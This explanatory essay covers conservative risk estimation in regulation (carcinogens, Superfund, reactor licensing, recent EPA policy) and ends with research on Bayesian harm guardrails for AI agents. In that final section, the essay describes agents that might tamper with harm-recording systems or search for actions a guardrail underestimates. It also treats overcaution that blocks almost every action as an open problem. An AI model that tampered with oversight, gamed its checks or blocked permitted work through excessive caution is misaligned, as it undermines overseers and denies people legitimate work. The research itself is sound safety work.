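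Nichols and Zeckhauser treat this as a question of how to divide the work between scientists and officials. Risk assessment is the mainly scientific work of estimating a danger. Risk management is the choice of what to do about it, which also depends on costs, ethics and politics. Keeping the two apart stops officials from adjusting the science to suit a policy they already want, and stops scientists from settling policy questions through their choice of assumptions. Inflated estimates weaken this separation, because officials who know the figures are too high may discount them by guesswork or decide according to what an industry can afford.

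### How inflated estimates reverse a ranking

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main objection to cautious risk estimates is that they overstate some risks more than others, so officials can misjudge which risk is larger. Overstating every risk by the same factor would keep the ranking correct. Suppose chemical A causes 2 cancers per 100,000 users and chemical B causes 1. Assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10, so they report 4 for A and 10 for B. Suppose also that a regulator bans B and its million users all switch to A. By the official estimates, cancers should fall from 100 to 40, but they actually rise from 10 to 20.

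A regulator who wanted more protection could instead use the best estimates and give each cancer twice the weight. That would justify stricter controls on both chemicals without making B look worse than A.

Cautious estimates often exaggerate a risk more when scientists know less about it. In the debate over air bags, people considered estimates of lives saved far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Using the top of the range therefore raises the carcinogen figures much more, which draws money and attention away from better-understood dangers. New products are at a similar disadvantage because assessors have to guess how people will use them, which leaves room for high assumptions, while the risks of the older products they would replace may go unassessed.

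More research can make the exaggeration worse, so that a chemical looks more dangerous simply because more people have studied it. In the 1980s, EPA's practice was to use results from the most sensitive animal strain tested. Suppose each test is accurate on average on a logarithmic scale, with a typical error of a factor of three. The higher of two results will typically overstate the risk by a factor of nearly 2, and the highest of four by about 3.

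EPA's 1985 decision to tighten the limit on lead in petrol shows how lopsided a comparison of risks can become. The agency estimated that 150,000 fewer children would have potentially hazardous blood lead levels. The change might also prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would probably contain more benzene, which causes cancer.

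EPA had estimated the risks of benzene and lead very differently. For benzene, its analysts started with workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million, extrapolated linearly to outdoor levels of a few parts per billion, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, they counted only harms that studies had documented at or near existing levels of exposure. Their estimate of adult deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59, the group with the best data. If they had treated lead as they treated benzene, they would have extended that estimate to women, other races and other ages, making it many times higher.

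The mismatch didn't change the decision. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was under four cancers a year. Further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would fall overall, because fewer drivers would ruin their catalytic converters with leaded petrol.

### When the only outcomes are cancer and no cancer

Some defenders of upper bounds appeal to risk aversion, the willingness to give up something on average to avoid a gamble. Nichols and Zeckhauser reply with a choice between two chemicals. One has a known cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 for each year of exposure. The other has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The known chemical may feel safer, but the overall risk from the uncertain one is

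0.05 × (1 in 1,000) = 1 in 20,000,

which is half as large.

Risk aversion doesn't affect this choice because a person either gets cancer or doesn't. If u is the utility of staying healthy, v the utility of getting cancer and p the overall probability of cancer, expected utility is

u − p(u − v).

The option with the lower p is better, however terrible cancer is. Insurance is different because it changes the possible outcomes. The flood firm, for example, could sensibly buy a policy that removes its largest loss, even if it does not exaggerate the chance of a flood.

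For a whole population, there are many possible outcomes, because the number of people who get cancer can vary. Suppose a million people will use one of the two chemicals. (Nichols and Zeckhauser give 10 and 100 cancers for this example, but their own risk figures imply 100 and 1,000.)

| | Known chemical | Uncertain chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Each user's annual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
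| Expected cancers a year | 100 | 50 |
| Average cancers in the worst 5% of cases | about 121 | 1,000 |

With the known chemical, the cases are independent and the total stays close to 100. With the uncertain one, everyone's risk depends on the same unknown fact, so there will be either no cancers or about 1,000. A society would have reason to choose the known chemical if it considered 1,000 cancers more than 20 times as bad as 100. Risk aversion is therefore relevant when harms are correlated, although choosing the known chemical would double each user's own risk.

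Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that deaths that occur together deserve as much extra weight as some writers give them. These writers have proposed that the loss from an accident rises with the square of the number killed, which would make preventing one accident that kills 1,000 people worth as much as preventing a million separate deaths. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that environmental cancers are usually too few and too scattered to resemble a catastrophe. An EPA study, using all the standard cautious assumptions, attributed fewer than 2,000 cancers a year to several dozen air pollutants, out of about 850,000 nationwide.

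Even a society that accepted the squared rule would have no reason to inflate the probability. Suppose new research cuts the chance that the uncertain chemical is dangerous from 5% to 0.1%. Under the squared rule, its expected loss falls from 50,000 to 1,000, compared with about 10,000 for the known chemical, so the society should switch to the uncertain one. An agency that still used the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 would stay with the known chemical, even though it is expected to cause 100 cancers a year and the uncertain one is expected to cause 1.

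The same reasoning applies to the dread of cancer. If people think a death from cancer is worse than one from a car crash, an agency can give the cancer death more weight. If the agency also inflates the chance of cancer, it counts the same concern twice.

### Margins that multiply

In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example from the 1980s, doubling each of five independent factors produces a 32-fold overestimate. Overestimates also compound when assessors choose a high percentile for each factor, and they can calculate how unlikely the final figure is.

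Suppose a risk is the product of three independent quantities, such as the concentration of a chemical in soil, the amount of soil people swallow and the number of years they are exposed. Each quantity is lognormally distributed (its logarithm is normally distributed), with a 95th percentile 2.7 times its mean. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives a risk 20 times the mean risk, while combining the full distributions and taking the 95th percentile of the result gives 3.7 times the mean risk.

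The second approach limits the exaggeration however uncertain the risk is. If σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, the 95th percentile of a lognormal distribution is

e^(1.645σ − σ²/2)

times its mean. This ratio is highest when σ is 1.645, where it is 3.9. Very wide uncertainty pulls the mean up towards the 95th percentile, and eventually past it.

The true risk has about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the 20-fold figure. For this kind of calculation, Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, multiplies three probabilities of 0.05 together and gets about 0.01%. That is the chance that all three quantities exceed their 95th percentiles, but their product can also exceed the assessor's figure if one is extremely high and the others are only moderately high.

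The best-known measurement of this effect comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997) compared EPA's risk estimates for 141 sites with estimates that used mean values for contaminant concentration, length of exposure and the amount people ingest. EPA's estimates were 27 times as high, which is what tripling each of three factors would produce.

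EPA generally requires a cleanup if the lifetime cancer risk exceeds 1 in 10,000, and has discretion between that level and 1 in a million. Using mean values would have moved over 40% of the sites that required a cleanup into the discretionary range. The comparison left EPA's toxicity values unchanged, so it probably understates the total effect of the agency's caution. It also doesn't measure how many cancers the extra cleanups prevented or what else the money could have bought.

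Some of the 27-fold difference may reflect a choice about whom to protect. Since 1992, EPA has aimed to estimate exposure for people near the top of the range. A figure that is too high for the average neighbour may be accurate for someone who lives beside the site for 30 years. Setting a standard to protect that person is a decision about fairness, and a regulator can make it without overstating anyone's risk.

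Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, object that EPA gave no explicit weight to the number of people in danger. Suppose ten people live near one site, each with a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 people live near another, each with a risk of 1 in 100,000. The expected number of cancers is 0.01 at the first site and 1 at the second. A rule based only on individual risk requires cleanup of the first site and leaves the second to EPA's discretion.

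They also criticise EPA for giving hypothetical future residents the same weight as people already exposed. Viscusi later recalled an example from the judge Stephen Breyer, in which EPA wanted a site to be clean enough for children to eat its soil on more than 200 days a year, although the site was a swamp and no children were eating soil there.

In *The Superfund Debate*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology* (2000), Katherine Probst argues that better risk figures would not settle such questions, because choosing between individual and population risk is a value judgement. She says that counting total cases puts little value on serious threats to small groups. In 1995, EPA began basing its cleanups on the likely future use of the land. This led to cheaper remedies that leave more contamination in place and protect people only if somebody enforces the restrictions on the land. Land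 use can also change unexpectedly. At Love Canal in New York, one of the cases that led to Superfund, developers had built houses on a former industrial site.

### The defence of cautious estimates

Adam Finkel, then a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to the critics in an essay adapted from a 1989 law-journal article. He accepts that uneven caution distorts priorities. For example, assessors often assume that somebody lives at the boundary of a chemical plant and is always downwind. This may be nearly true at one plant and absurd at another, so the two risk estimates aren't comparable. But he thinks the critics exaggerate the problem and their remedy has its own faults.

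One of his arguments concerns skewed distributions, in which a few very high values pull the mean far above the typical value. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about one home in five was above that. If the readings were lognormal, the median was about 2.4. An average like this can look exaggerated because it is probably too high for any given home, even when it is the correct average for the whole group.

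This is a strong argument against using the median or the most likely value, but not against using the mean, which already includes the tail. Nichols and Zeckhauser also reject the most likely value for this reason. Skewness justifies an estimate above the typical value, but not one 20 times the mean, as in the three-factor example.

Finkel also defends using an upper confidence limit when data are sparse. If 5 out of 50 rats develop tumours, the best guess is a 10% rate at that dose, but he considers this only weak evidence against a rate several times higher. The evidence is stronger than he suggests. If the true rate were 20%, five or fewer rats would develop tumours in about 5% of experiments, and if it were 30%, this would happen less than once in 1,000 experiments. The risk at the far lower doses that people encounter is usually much more uncertain.

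Omitted risks are a better reason for caution. Assessors often ignored indirect exposures, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from hot water during a shower. They also assumed that people vary as little in their susceptibility to cancer as laboratory rodents bred to be uniform. A high estimate may make up for such gaps, but Viscusi objects that nobody has shown a link between how cautious an estimate is and how much risk it omits. Where possible, adding the missing exposures to the calculation is better than relying on a blanket correction.

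Finkel also cites evidence that the standard methods were roughly accurate on average. For about two dozen substances with reasonably good data on both animals and humans, one research group found that cautious estimates from animals agreed fairly well with the cancer rates observed in people. But estimates that agree on average can still be wrong for individual chemicals, so the objection about rankings remains.

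Best estimates can misrank risks too. In Nichols and Zeckhauser's example, one chemical has a best estimate of 1.9 cancers per 100,000 people, so it ranks as slightly less dangerous than a second chemical known to cause 2. But there is a 10% chance that the first chemical's true figure is 10, five times the second's. Ranking by upper bounds ranks the first chemical as more dangerous, which has a 90% chance of being wrong. No single number can prevent such errors, but choosing the chemical with the lower mean gives fewer expected cancers.

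Finkel argues that a best estimate also contains a value judgement, because it depends on how much one minds errors in each direction. The median minimizes the average size of the error, while the mean minimizes the average squared error and so gives large errors more weight. For the radon readings, the two differ by a factor of four. Nichols and Zeckhauser prefer the mean because multiplying it by the number of people exposed gives the expected number of cases. But where the evidence doesn't show which model is right, they would have to rely on subjective probabilities from experts who disagree.

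Attempts to remove excessive caution can go too far, as happened with methylene chloride, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. In the 1980s, EPA cut its official estimate of the chemical's potency by a factor of 9. But researchers at the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences analysed the uncertainty and found that a consistent 95th-percentile estimate would have been 1.5 times the old figure, or 13.5 times the new one. If the uncertainty was roughly lognormal, the mean was at least 3.5 times EPA's new figure, so the agency had gone well below the best estimate.

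Finkel proposes giving officials the full range of possible risks, with a probability for each, and letting them choose how cautious to be. Nichols and Zeckhauser also want assessors to report a range with probabilities, but they would base most decisions on the mean. Finkel warns that such analyses are expensive and hard to explain, and that interested parties can manipulate them.

In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a National Research Council committee advised EPA to keep its default assumptions, explain the reasons for them, set out when assessors could depart from them and quantify uncertainty. The members couldn't agree on how cautious the defaults should be, so the report includes two opposing papers. Finkel argued for "plausible conservatism", while Roger McClellan and Warner North argued for giving more weight to the best available science.

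In *Science and Decisions* (2009), another committee recommended keeping a default unless an alternative was clearly superior. It also urged EPA to design each assessment around the choices officials face and to allow for differences in people's susceptibility to cancer, one of the gaps Finkel had identified.

### Reactor licensing

Nuclear regulators have gone further than health agencies in moving caution out of the estimate. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a reactor's cooling water escapes and its fuel heats up. US rules from 1974 required a plant's owner to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal tubes around the fuel, called cladding, at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and to calculate the temperature with deliberately pessimistic methods known as Appendix K.

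By the mid-1980s, governments and industry had spent about $1.5 billion studying such accidents. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported in a 1985 draft paper that temperatures in simulated accidents at a test reactor were more than 600°F lower than those calculated under Appendix K. One reason was that the required method overstated the heat from radioactive decay by more than 20% early in the accident. But research also found that one of the required models, though meant to be pessimistic, underestimated the danger.

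The staff considered allowing realistic calculations and lowering the 2,200°F limit to cover the uncertainty. They preferred to keep the limit and have owners calculate the uncertainty as well. Warren Minners, an official who reviewed the draft, supported the change in *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide* but saw a "fatal flaw" because the draft did not specify how cautious the final comparison with the limit had to be. The staff would have had to decide case by case.

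The final rule (*Federal Register*, 1988) allowed realistic models with an uncertainty evaluation and kept Appendix K as an option. Analysts call the realistic approach "best estimate plus uncertainty". Kloos and Pointner (2016), in *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*, give a typical form of the test, which requires at least a 95% probability that the cladding will stay at or below 1,200°C. This is a chance constraint, so the caution is visible in the decision rule.

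One common way to apply the test is to run the computer model 59 times with randomly drawn inputs. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. If the hottest run is below the limit, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the 95th percentile is too. This method accounts for uncertainty in the inputs but not for faults in the model.

Suppose an Appendix K calculation gives a peak temperature of 2,150°F, while a realistic calculation gives a mean of 1,500°F with a standard deviation of 150°F. If the uncertainty is normal, the 95th percentile is about 1,750°F. Using that figure instead of the Appendix K result increases the plant's margin below the 2,200°F limit from 50°F to 450°F, and the owner can use some of that margin to raise the reactor's power or run the fuel more efficiently.

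The NRC staff expected the change to allow extra electricity production worth several hundred million dollars a year. That forecast relied on power increases of about 5%. Minners called that figure unsupported but thought even a small increase would make the change worthwhile. The commission judged that a 5% increase would have a negligible effect on public risk. It also argued that unrealistic calculations could lead to poorer cooling systems and operating procedures, in which case caution in the estimate could reduce safety as well as output.

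It is harder to say how much extra power the rule allowed reactors to produce. Around 2000, NRC staff noted that most emergency-cooling evaluations still used Appendix K. In 1999 the agency had allowed the Comanche Peak 2 reactor in Texas to increase its power by 1%, but this increase came from better instruments rather than the rule. The instruments had reduced the uncertainty about the reactor's power, so the owner no longer needed the full margin that Appendix K required for that uncertainty.

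Realistic methods have since become common. Westinghouse (2024) reports that plant owners have adopted its latest one for dozens of operating reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *Technical Feasibility of Large Uprate* (2026) describes tools that the laboratory's researchers are building to apply the approach to much larger power increases. But a plant's output also depends on its turbines, other equipment and other safety limits, so one can't credit every increase at these plants to the 1988 rule.

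### US policy since 2025

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order on federal agencies' use of science that President Trump signed in May 2025, requires agencies to document their uncertainties and be open about how likely their assumptions are. Agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where such assumptions are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action". One of the order's examples concerns the North Atlantic right whale. According to the White House, the fisheries agency adopted a worst-case projection that it thought was very likely wrong, and an appeals court overturned the resulting opinion.

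The order discourages caution in estimates without banning it. It contains no test for when an assumption is "overly" precautionary, its exception for pertinent assumptions could be broad, and it doesn't require agencies to use the mean. It also doesn't govern the non-scientific parts of a decision, so an agency may still set a strict standard based on an accurate estimate if its statute allows.

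In an April memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (2026), EPA deputy administrator David Fotouhi criticised the agency's IRIS programme for stacking cautious assumptions, which he says can produce a "safe" level far below what occurs naturally in the environment or the human body. The memo assigns toxicity assessments to the offices that write regulations. Existing IRIS values stay public with a disclaimer, and those offices are to review their past use of them. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that state and tribal programmes that use the values also have decisions to make.

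IRIS was part of EPA's research office until February 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. Fotouhi argues that choosing a dose-response curve or a safety factor involves policy judgements, and that the regulatory offices are best placed to make them for their own laws. Leaving these choices to those offices may reduce the compounding that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised, but it also weakens the separation they wanted. People who write a regulation may find it easier to choose the assumptions that support it, whether they want it strict or lenient.

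Other changes are still in progress. In December 2025, EPA proposed to stop using the IRIS values in its formaldehyde assessment. The agency cited the executive order and concerns from two advisory committees, according to Mondaq's *EPA Seeks Public Comment on Updated Formaldehyde Risk Assessment Under TSCA*. EPA has also proposed to let assessors of industrial chemicals consider workers' protective equipment. It reports in *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) that it is still looking for opportunities to develop agency-wide guidance.

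The clearest test so far is ethylene oxide, a cancer-causing gas used to sterilise medical equipment. In 2024, EPA used a 2016 estimate of the gas's cancer risk to set strict limits on emissions from sterilisation plants. In March 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to repeal the limits based on this estimate. It argued mainly that the law doesn't permit a second review of the risk, but also that the estimate was too uncertain to rely on. Using the central estimate instead of the upper confidence limit could lower the figure by a factor of up to three, choosing another model that fits the data could lower it by up to two, and doing both could lower it by up to five.

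EPA's 2016 risk estimate was about 60 times the one it used in 2006, according to Vargas (2026) in *EPA Proposed Rescinding Ethylene Oxide Emissions Standards for Commercial Sterilizers*. A fivefold cut would still leave it about 12 times the 2006 estimate. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected an industry challenge to EPA's use of the 2016 estimate. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, opposes the proposal on legal and health grounds in *EPN Comments on EtO NESHAP Reconsideration* (2026).

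EPA expects the whole proposal to increase emissions by 7.8 tons a year compared with the 2024 rule. It calculated how much the plants would save in engineering costs but gave no figure for the effect on health, citing limits in its data and methods. The agency has therefore rejected a cautious estimate of the harm without replacing it with a best estimate.

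## What happens when a cautious harm estimate decides which actions an AI agent may take?

A very cautious harm estimate keeps an AI agent safe mainly by stopping it from doing much. In a simulation by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2025), the most cautious settings prevented most accidents but blocked almost every action. Moderate settings did about as well as the ordinary best estimate.

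A guardrail is a program that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the estimated chance of harm is above a threshold. The guardrail studied here keeps a list of theories about how the world works. Each theory has a posterior probability (its probability given the data so far) and gives a chance of harm for every action. The best estimate is the average of those chances, weighted by the posterior probabilities. The cautious estimate instead uses a theory that is still plausible but predicts more harm.

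The researchers explain the difference with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, so the majority can outvote the correct member. Suppose nine members of ten put the chance of harm at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% threshold allows the action, even though the true chance of harm is 50% if the tenth member is right.

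A guardrail that uses the highest harm estimate from any member blocks the action. But in nine out of ten such cases, the risk is only 0.1%. If the threshold correctly reflects the gains and losses, using the average estimate still gives the best mean outcome. However, the average can't guarantee that a particular action's true risk is below the threshold, and Bengio and colleagues want that guarantee.

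### Two bounds on the true risk

The first bound is for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Write P(τ) for the posterior probability of theory τ and h(τ) for the chance of harm it gives. The guardrail picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product P(τ) × h(τ). With enough data, the true theory τ* almost surely ends up with the highest posterior probability. From then on,

P(τ\*) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ̃) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ\*) × h(τ\*).

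The first inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*), so the cautious theory never understates the true risk.

The theorem doesn't specify when "from then on" begins, and before that point the guardrail can underestimate the risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 10% and puts the chance of harm at 40%, while a rival has a posterior of 90% and puts it at 5%. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 4% for the true theory and 4.5% for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's figure of 5%, an eighth of the true risk.

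With plenty of data, the estimate can be far too high instead. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 99.999% and puts the chance of harm at one in a million, while a rival with the remaining 0.001% puts it at 90%. Posterior times harm probability is about nine times as large for the rival, so the guardrail uses the rival's estimate and treats the action as 90% likely to cause harm.

An agent's data usually aren't independent, because what it has seen affects what it does next. For this case, the guardrail uses a credible set, which is a short list of theories that are still plausible. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The harm estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

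For example, suppose five theories have posterior probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and the chance of harm under them is 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, respectively.

| α | Theories kept | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 20% |
| 0.005 | 5 | 60% |

The best estimate here is 3%. A high α therefore gives a figure below the best estimate, even though the method takes a maximum, while a low α gives a figure up to 20 times as high.

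Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm estimate is at least as high as the true risk. This holds for every action at every time, not just for one action chosen in advance.

The proof tracks W, which is 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory, so W rises when the data make that theory look less likely. Suppose a coin is fair, but the guardrail gives equal prior weight to the true theory and to one in which the coin lands heads 90% of the time. W starts at 2. Heads would raise it to 2.8 and tails would lower it to 1.2. Since the coin is fair, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the average W after the flip is still 2.

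In general, each observation multiplies W by the observation's probability under the whole list of theories, divided by its probability under the truth. Averaging this ratio over what the truth would produce cancels the denominator and leaves a sum of probabilities, which can't exceed 1. W therefore never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale.

The researchers compare W to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, a buyer could expect to profit by waiting to sell at that price, so the chance can be at most 5%. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, means that the posterior of the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 5% of its prior. If α is smaller than 5% of the prior, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true theory always stays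 in the credible set, and while it does, the maximum over that set can't be lower than the true risk.

### The truth has to be on the list

Both bounds assume that the guardrail's list of theories includes the true one and that its prior probability is positive. Without this, the posterior may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail with only two theories, one that the coin is biased towards heads and the other that it is equally biased towards tails. The posterior almost surely swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other.

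Suppose heads means harm, and the two theories put the chance of heads at 70% and 30%. Once tails has come up six more times than heads, the 70% theory has a posterior of about 0.6%. With α at 0.01, that theory drops out of the set, and the guardrail puts the risk at 30% when it is really 50%.

A longer list is more likely to include the true theory, but it leaves less prior probability for each theory. One common prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, so a true theory of 100 bits would have a prior probability of about 10⁻³⁰. For a 95% guarantee, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail would have to take into account extremely improbable theories, including any that rate harm as very likely.

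The assumption is also hard to check. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a post that LessWrong's automated filter rejected under the site's ban on AI-written work, argues that checking it for a system acting in the open world would mean verifying that the system's whole model of the world is adequate. That verification is a large part of the safety problem the bound was meant to solve.

### The exploding bandit

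To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent that chooses among ten slot-machine arms for up to 25 steps. Each arm has a random subset of ten features. The agent can see an arm's features but has to learn which ones add 1 to the arm's average reward and which add nothing. The reward from each pull varies around the arm's average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends.

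The best arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety. The researchers set the explosion limit at the expected average reward of the best arm, which works out at about 4.1. For an agent that kept pulling one arm, the set-up implies these results:

| Average reward per pull | Explosion risk per pull | Explosion risk over 25 pulls | Average total reward |
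|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2% | 25 |
| 2 | 1.7% | 35% | 41 |
| 3 | 13% | 97% | 22 |
| 4 | 45% | nearly 100% | 9 |

Moving from the safest arm to the next one doubles the reward per pull and shortens the average episode only a little. A still riskier arm gives more reward per pull but usually explodes so early that the total reward falls.

The simulated agent had no access to these averages. It chose arms at random, giving more weight to those with higher expected rewards based on its past observations. In each comparison, a guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated explosion risk was above a threshold, and the episode ended if it blocked all ten. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and tried several thresholds.

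With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. Raising α increased reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 10%, reward began to fall at high values of α because so many episodes ended early. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. The guardrail based on the bound for independent data was about as restrictive, though the data weren't independent.

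For intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed similarly to one that used the ordinary posterior average. It sometimes had less reward and more explosions, and sometimes more reward and fewer explosions. The average-based guardrail also had no explosions when the threshold was low, so lowering the threshold could make it safer without changing the harm estimate.

However, the experiment's setup favoured the average. The researchers drew the hidden reward rule from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, so the agent's best estimates were calibrated. Cautious estimates can help more when the prior is wrong, a case this experiment didn't test.

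The formal guarantee is very restrictive in this setting. There are 1,024 possible reward rules with equal prior probability, so the theorem gives a guarantee only when α is below 1/1,024. With α that small, the credible set at the first step includes all 1,024 rules, even the one in which every feature adds to the reward. With a 10% threshold, the guardrail would block every arm with three or more features. In about 57% of episodes, it would block all ten arms and end the episode before the first pull.

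Higher values of α don't have this problem, but they can miss the most dangerous actions. In a separate run with no blocking or explosions, the guardrail overestimated the risk much more often than the theorem required, but mostly for safer actions. For actions with a true explosion risk of 50%, a guardrail with a high α usually underestimated the risk.

A perfect estimate doesn't make an episode safe if the threshold is too high. At a threshold of 10%, explosions were common even with a guardrail that used the true reward rule. If every pull had a 10% risk, about 93% of full episodes would end in an explosion.

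### Theories that the data can't separate

A cautious guardrail has its clearest advantage when two theories fit all the data so far but predict different levels of harm from an untried action. Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that might tamper with the system that records harm. In one theory, harm is what actually happens, and in the other it is whatever the system records. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the data don't change their relative odds.

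Suppose the first theory, which treats tampering as harmful, is correct but has only 1% of the posterior probability. The average estimate of the risk from tampering would be about 1%. If α is small enough to keep both theories in the set, the maximum estimate is close to 100%, and the guardrail blocks the first attempt.

The same mechanism can block a harmless action forever. A theory in which a safe but untried action is catastrophic may fit the data just as well, and blocking the action prevents anyone from collecting evidence against that theory. The pessimistic learner that never tries the second slot machine has the same problem. The researchers list overcaution first among their open problems. They want a guardrail that neither underestimates harm nor massively overestimates it, but they have no bound on how much the guardrail might restrict an agent.

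In the blog post *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio stresses that more computing power would bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, which could make such a system safer as AI advances. This would reduce calculation errors, but it wouldn't rule out an alarming theory that fits all the available data.

The agent may also learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, which is another open problem. An agent that searches many actions for one that passes will tend to find actions whose risks the guardrail underestimates, much as picking the option with the highest estimated value tends to select one whose value is overestimated (the optimizer's curse).

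### Asking a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggest limiting overcaution by using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which studies a pessimistic agent that can hand a decision to a human or to a policy already known to be safe.

The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then picks the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. Before each action, it also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior, and calculates the mentor's expected reward in that world. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's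 worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The safety result covers events that have never happened before, including disasters that nobody knows how to describe. For any such event E that isn't too complex to detect, the agent has a model that matches the true world until E happens and gives zero reward ever after. The data can't count against this model while E hasn't happened. If β is high enough to keep it on the list, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks the mentor. The probability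 that the agent itself never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) ÷ (c × w),

where w is the true world model's prior probability and c is the prior probability of the zero-reward model divided by w. If w is 0.1 and c is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 0.999995. A period of mentor-led training can raise w, which makes the required β less extreme.

This argument applies whether or not E is bad. An agent this pessimistic is equally unwilling to cause a harmless or beneficial event for the first time, so the mentor has to cause it first.

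The mentor also puts only a weak limit on how much reward the agent loses through caution. If the best possible policy scores 100 and the mentor scores 80, the theorem allows the agent to stay 20 points below the best policy forever. The results don't limit losses during learning, and nobody can compute the ideal agent unless its models are very simple. Cohen and Hutter explain that limits on the total shortfall are impossible in general, because a single mistake can leave an agent in a trap. They also cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Nobody has yet shown that a mentor would keep the harm guardrail's overcaution within a stated limit.

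### LawZero's 2026 proposal

LawZero, where Bengio is scientific director, is developing a "Scientist AI" that it would train only to estimate the probability of events. The latest design, described in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), replaces the maximum over a credible set with an approximation to the ordinary posterior average. Designers would instead add caution by setting the threshold low enough to allow for errors in the estimate.

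The guardrail compares the probability of harm, p, with and without the system's answer. It withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least the threshold. Suppose the threshold corresponds to a doubling of the odds. The guardrail then blocks an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000, but allows one that raises it from 10% to almost 18%.

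Many small increases can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds by just under 0.1, each would pass a threshold of 0.1, but together they could multiply the odds by about 22,000 and turn a risk of one in a million into about 2%. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole deployment. Developers would still have to check or assume that answers that pass individually also meet this second limit.

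The new paper's safety theorem is about the chance of harm according to the posterior, while the 2025 bounds are about the true chance. The theorem limits the probability that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to cause serious harm. This limit is the product of two quantities that the researchers argue are small but can't compute directly. They still assume that the system's models include a correct one.

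The design assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Withholding one could be dangerous if, for example, a doctor were waiting for urgent advice, and the researchers acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how many useful answers the guardrail would block.

An answer can also change the risk it describes. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed. Answers of 10% and 90% could both come true, because the first might scare off investors and the second might attract them. A system that chooses between the two influences the outcome, so Heitzig proposes that it report a set of probabilities selected by a fixed mathematical rule. A guardrail could then restore some caution to the estimate by using the highest probability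 in the set to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or defer the decision.

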